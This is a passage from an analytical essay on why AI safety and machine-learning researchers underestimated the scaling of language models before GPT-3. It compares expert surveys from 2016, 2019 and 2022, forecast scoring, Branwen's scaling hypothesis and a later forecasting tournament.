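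The same reasoning applies to scaling. Someone who believed in 2018 that larger networks would lead to AGI, and that AGI would be dangerous, had an obvious motive to keep quiet. Writers did express this worry, at least after GPT-3. When someone explained in a 2020 forum comment why OpenAI's rivals had failed to bet on scaling, one reader asked whether it was wise to draw attention to this, since the comment amounted to an argument for competing with OpenAI. Henryaj now makes the same complaint about the scaling laws. He argues that by making the returns predictable, they made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, though he accepts that all of this might have happened anyway.

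The policies are on record, but nobody has produced a hashed prediction or a dated private document showing that many safety researchers privately knew scaling would work, so that claim is a guess. Researchers' actions are slightly better evidence of what they expected. Christiano moved to OpenAI, and Amodei asked for ten thousand chips. MIRI spent 2017 to 2020 on a new research programme of its own, which suggests that its leaders either didn't expect large language models to matter soon or saw nothing useful to do about them.

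Even the best-informed people were less sure about scaling than this theory of secrecy requires. Amodei had run the experiments, written the memo and helped to build GPT-2, but by his own account he was unsure in 2019 whether scaling would work.

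## Comparing the explanations with what other AI researchers believed

Most AI researchers before GPT-3 did not work on safety. They had no stake in agent foundations and little reason to hide a belief in scaling. If they also gave scaling little weight, MIRI's research agenda can't fully explain why safety researchers did. Surveys from 2016, 2019 and 2022 give a fair idea of what these other researchers expected, although only the 2022 survey included a direct question about scaling.

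### Machine-learning researchers in 2016

People from AI Impacts and FHI ran the 2016 survey, which Yudkowsky cited in his essay on fire alarms. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the results. The team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21 per cent) replied. They were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The team called this "high-level machine intelligence", a stricter standard than AGI. The combined forecast gave it a 10 per cent chance within nine years and a 50 per cent chance within 45, or by about 2061.

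The answers do look as soft as Yudkowsky thought. *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2016) reports that respondents who named the date when the chance of success would reach 50 per cent typically chose one 40 years away, but those who estimated the chance of success within 40 years typically gave 30 per cent. Researchers with first degrees from Asia expected to wait 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected to wait 74. Only 39 per cent of respondents said they had thought about the question a lot.

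The team also asked what misunderstandings lay behind public worries about AI. Of the 74 researchers who described one, 13 thought people underestimated how far away AGI was at the current rate of progress, and two thought people overestimated it.

### Forecasts for language tasks

Respondents also estimated when AI would manage 32 narrower tasks. Levermore (2023) judged which of these tasks AI systems had publicly achieved by February 2023. The table lists nine that involve language, with the year by which Grace and colleagues' respondents gave AI an even chance of success.

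| Task | Even chance by | Achieved by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2023 | Yes |
| Transcribe speech in noisy places as well as a person | 2024 | Yes |
| Translate as well as a bilingual amateur | 2024 | No |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | Yes |
| Handle telephone banking | 2024 | No |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | No |
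| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | Yes |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | Yes |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | No |

All five successes came before the dates by which the surveyed experts had given them a 50% chance. Levermore admits that some of the other verdicts are debatable, and they were made just before GPT-4 was released. In the forum version of the post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*, Levermore declined to add GPT-4 to the count because doing so would have broken the scoring rules.

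Machine-learning researchers expected useful language systems within about a decade, and if anything their forecasts were slightly too late. So an expectation that language software would stall can't explain why they put high-level machine intelligence in the 2060s. They seem to have thought that a machine could answer questions and write code without any progress on the hard part of general intelligence.

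Across all 32 tasks, Levermore counted ten successes where the researchers had expected about nine. Text generation and coding had gone faster than they expected, games and robotics slower. Levermore also gave the forecasts a Brier score, which is the average of

(f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the task was achieved and 0 if it wasn't. Lower is better, and answering 50 per cent every time earns 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Shuffling their forecasts among the tasks raised this to 0.31, so they had some idea of which tasks were easier. But anyone who gave every task the same 28 per cent chance, which amounts to nine successes in 32, would have scored about 0.22. (Levermore rounded many probabilities down, which probably cost the researchers a little.) This is a respectable performance by people forecasting their own field, though not a very informative one.

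### Hardware, data and ideas

The 2016 survey came closest to asking about scaling in a set of questions about the previous decade. Hardware had become 20 times cheaper over those ten years. How much less progress would AI have made if it had become only 5 times cheaper? If progress depended only on the logarithm of computing power per dollar, the field would have made

log 5 / log 20 ≈ 0.54

of the progress it did make, a loss of 46 per cent. The median answer was 50 per cent. Respondents also gave a median loss of 50 per cent for half as much progress in algorithms, 40 per cent for half the work on data sets, 40 per cent for half the funding, and 30 per cent for half the researchers' effort. Between 59 and 71 people answered each question.

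These figures make sense if the inputs multiply, so that faster computers help little without good algorithms to run on them. They can't be shares of the credit, because if cheaper hardware accounted for all the progress, halving the rate of new ideas would have made no difference. Each respondent saw only three of the five questions, so disagreement among respondents may also be part of the explanation. Either way, the typical machine-learning researcher rated hardware and ideas as equally important. That gives hardware much less weight than the scaling hypothesis does, but much more than Yudkowsky's parable about addition, in which extra hardware is useless until somebody has the insight.

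Grace and colleagues pointed out that AI performance had improved quite regularly in areas such as computer vision and game playing, and suggested that experts could use these trends to make forecasts. Some people in the safety community were evidently thinking about extrapolation in 2017. But they had in mind performance plotted against time, which can't show how much a larger budget would improve performance.

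### What changed between GPT-2 and GPT-3

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a second survey, run mostly in September and October 2019, when GPT-2 had been public for seven months and GPT-3 was eight months away. The 296 respondents gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. The 2016 answers, analysed the same way, gave 2058. The 2019 definition was easier to satisfy, since it required machines to outperform the typical paid worker at only 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks, so researchers may have become slightly more pessimistic even though the date barely moved.

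Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, using the original definition, and matched 49 of them to their earlier replies. This group's even-chance date moved from 2062 to 2076. The change isn't statistically significant with so few people, but it gives no sign that GPT-2 had shortened their timelines.

In 2016, researchers expected an AI to write a bestselling novel by 2059. In 2019, they expected it by 2034, even though the question had become harder. Researchers were now asked when somebody would publicly do this, not just when it would be feasible. The 2059 date comes from Zhang and colleagues' method of combining the 2016 answers, while Grace and colleagues had put it at 2049. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the new language networks may explain the shift.

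Researchers had thus noticed the progress in language and brought a language forecast forward by 25 years, but they left their forecast for human-level intelligence unchanged. Across respondents, the two kinds of forecast were not significantly correlated. Many safety researchers similarly saw that GPT-2 was impressive but didn't think it had much to do with AGI.

### Language researchers in 2022

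By 2022, two years after GPT-3, the scaling laws were famous. That year, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reported a survey of 327 active researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that GPT-3 had most obviously affected. The respondents were about 5 per cent of those eligible. Of those who took a side, 17 per cent agreed that existing techniques, scaled up with the data and computing power that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field.

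Respondents also guessed how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement. Their average guess for this one was 47 per cent, the least accurate in the survey. They guessed that 58 per cent would agree that the field paid too much attention to scale, and 72 per cent did. Language researchers greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed in scaling, presumably because its advocates got more attention.

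The statement about scaling was strong, and somebody who gave it a 40 per cent chance of being true would have had to disagree. In the same survey, 57 per cent agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards AGI. About half thought that some important problems would require explicit linguistic structure, and about half thought that some would require strong assumptions designed by experts. These last two views resemble the expectation of a missing insight, though most of the people who held them had no connection with MIRI.

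The sample also leaned towards people with reasons to dislike scale. Almost three-quarters were academics, who can rarely afford to train the largest models, and respondents who thought private companies had too much influence also tended to think the field focused too much on scale. Even allowing for that, a safety researcher's doubts in 2018 hardly need a special explanation if five in six of the language researchers surveyed rejected the strong claim two years after GPT-3.

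### Branwen's explanation

Branwen attributes the general neglect of scaling to a lack of conviction. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes Sutskever's view that the ideas already existed, and that the field needed data, computing power and somebody who believed that combining them would work. Google Brain and DeepMind had the chips, money and staff, but Branwen argues that Google Brain wanted results it could soon use in products, while DeepMind was working through the brain's abilities one at a time. He thinks OpenAI had less to lose from an unusual bet because it could never have beaten DeepMind by taking the same approach. In late October 2020, five months after GPT-3, Branwen noted that nobody else had announced a comparable model of even 17 billion parameters, the size Microsoft had reached before GPT-3.

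Five months isn't long to plan, fund and train a very large model. A forum reader also objected that Microsoft and Nvidia had already built models with billions of parameters because bigger models worked better, without any theory of AGI. The reader argued that a lack of conviction would delay such companies by a few years at most. Branwen replied that a few years matter a lot if AGI is only ten years away. They disagree mostly about how much the delay matters, and both could be right that ordinary commercial motives would have led to large models eventually.

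Branwen is harsher about academic experts. Branwen writes that they spent the mid-2010s calmly explaining why brute force could not work, made no numerical forecasts that could prove them wrong, and then mostly failed to admit their mistake. Branwen concludes that they have no coherent model of AI progress. Levermore's scores suggest a milder judgment of the researchers who did give numbers, since their forecasts for specific tasks were roughly right on average. Branwen's conclusion fits their AGI forecasts better, because the dates they gave varied with the wording of the question and did not reflect progress the researchers themselves had noticed.

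Branwen has asked elsewhere whether everyone else was wrong for good reasons or bad ones. The ancient Greeks had excellent reasons to reject the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. If the Earth moved, the stars should have appeared to shift over the year, but nobody could see this shift because the stars were much further away than anyone imagined. A researcher who read the Baidu paper and doubted scaling because halving the loss would take 36,000 times the data was also wrong for a good reason, unlike someone who only ever listed ways scaling might fail. One way to tell them apart is to ask what result would have changed their mind, but few people wrote that down before 2020.

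### How much foresight was reasonable

*We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a forum post written after ChatGPT's release, argues that it is "a lot to ask" for anyone before GPT-2 to have described something like today's language models in detail and given it a serious probability. In 2016 the most exciting results came from game-playing programs. Robots, simulated evolution and closer imitation of the brain all had advocates, and even Christiano expected AGI to come from reinforcement learning. The post concedes that the possibility became foreseeable at some point between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

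Committing to current methods too early also had risks. One forum commenter imagined a small organisation that set out in 2010 to make that year's best AI designs safe. It might have attracted talent with early results, then moved to deep learning once it began to outperform other methods. Or it might have become a laughing stock by 2015 and put people off AI safety.

The usual reply is that nobody had to single out language models, because a modest probability was enough to act on, as Christiano had argued in 2016. Branwen makes a similar argument about the laboratories, saying that by 2020 scaling was credible enough to justify serious spending on finding out how far it would go. Suppose that in 2018 large language models were one of twenty equally plausible routes to AGI, and so had a 5 per cent chance. A field that divided its effort in proportion would have put one researcher in twenty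 on them. Safety funders were willing to support work that would probably fail, as Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI shows.

OpenAI's safety team alone may have supplied that one in twenty. The reply is a stronger criticism of funders outside the laboratories, who only needed to think scaling was possible to justify paying for a small study of it.

### The explanations side by side

If safety researchers discounted scaling for reasons specific to them, other AI researchers should have taken it more seriously, whereas a cause common to the whole field should have led both groups to similar views. The 2022 survey also found that 88 per cent of language researchers thought their field too focused on benchmarks, and 30 per cent expected its funding and jobs to fall by at least half within ten years.

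| Explanation | What it predicts about safety researchers | What it predicts about other researchers | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The curves were scattered | They rarely mention the curves, and take scaling seriously once they see them | The same, though specialists should find the curves sooner | Baidu's specialists missed earlier work, but most language researchers still rejected strong scaling claims in 2022, when the curves were famous |
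| AGI needs a new insight | They accept the curves and keep their AGI dates | The same, if the belief is common in AI | In 2019 the forecast for a bestseller moved by 25 years and the AGI date hardly moved |
| Unbounded analysis made compute irrelevant | MIRI ignores the curves, and safety teams at laboratories don't | No effect | MIRI and OpenAI differed as predicted, but doubt was common among people who never used the method |
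| Compute growth looked unaffordable | Those who follow the compute trend expect a slowdown | Some expect a slowdown too | Carey and Garfinkel argued this; 30 per cent of language researchers expected a slump, for reasons the survey didn't ask about |
| Benchmarks were misleading | They discount record scores | Doubts are strongest among people who use the tests | 88 per cent of language researchers complained about the focus on benchmarks |
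| Believers kept quiet | Dated private forecasts eventually appear | No effect, as most had no safety reason to hide their views | Some private notes and one memo are known, all from OpenAI |
| Few had the conviction to bet on scale | Most follow the prevailing opinion | Rich laboratories hold back | Nobody matched GPT-3 within five months, though several companies were already enlarging their models |

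Safety researchers and other AI researchers could have discounted scaling for different reasons. A mathematician at MIRI might have dismissed GPT-2 because it had no clear goals, and a linguist because it had no grammar. The two groups also weren't independent. Safety researchers commissioned the 2016 survey to learn what experts thought, and some of them may have settled on late dates for advanced AI partly because the experts had.

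### Remembering the forecasts that came true

Branwen's list of people who foresaw scaling (Moravec, Schmidhuber, Sutskever, Legg and Amodei) includes only people who turned out to be right. Suppose that in 2010 a hundred people had each picked one of twenty routes to AGI at random. About five would have picked the right one, and by 2020 they would have looked as if they had foreseen it. Several people on Branwen's list had reasons that anyone could examine, so they weren't necessarily guessing. But their success can't show that scaling was foreseeable unless it is compared with the record of everyone who argued as confidently for something else, and nobody has compiled that record.

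The problem is worse when the evidence is someone's memory. The forum post about AI takeoff suggests that nobody had expected companies to connect early general AI to the internet for profit, well before the AI became dangerous. A commenter answered that he had made much the same point in chapter 22 of a 2018 book. Another reader had bought the book and read a good part of it, but had never reached that chapter. The commenter also distinctly remembered arguing this online, but couldn't recall where and had no good way to search for it. The chapter is evidence that he foresaw this, while the online comments may well have existed but can't be checked by other people.

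Recollections of what everyone else thought deserve the same suspicion. The language researchers in 2022 misjudged their colleagues' current opinion of scaling by 30 percentage points, so accounts of opinion in 2018 could easily be as wrong. Surveys avoid some of this error because they preserve bad forecasts along with good ones, but scoring the forecasts still takes judgement. Zhang and colleagues count the task of beating professional players at Atari games as achieved in March 2020, when DeepMind published its Agent57 program, while Levermore still lists it as unmet three years later.

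### A forecasting tournament after GPT-3

Forecasters continued to underestimate scale after GPT-3. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament known as the XPT for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on earlier questions. One question was how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares the tournament's forecasts with Ajeya Cotra's model of when AI will transform the world, reports that the cost forecast had already proved inaccurate. It must have been too low, since a record cost can only go up. The amount of computation a dollar could buy had also moved outside the tournament's 90 per cent range.

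Cotra's model calculates a date for transformative AI from inputs such as the price of computing power and the growth in spending on it. The model produced an earlier date with the tournament's figures as inputs than the superforecasters gave when asked directly. The superforecasters may have had good reasons to distrust the model, but like the researchers of 2019, they kept a late date for AGI-like systems when their own narrower forecasts could have supported an earlier one.
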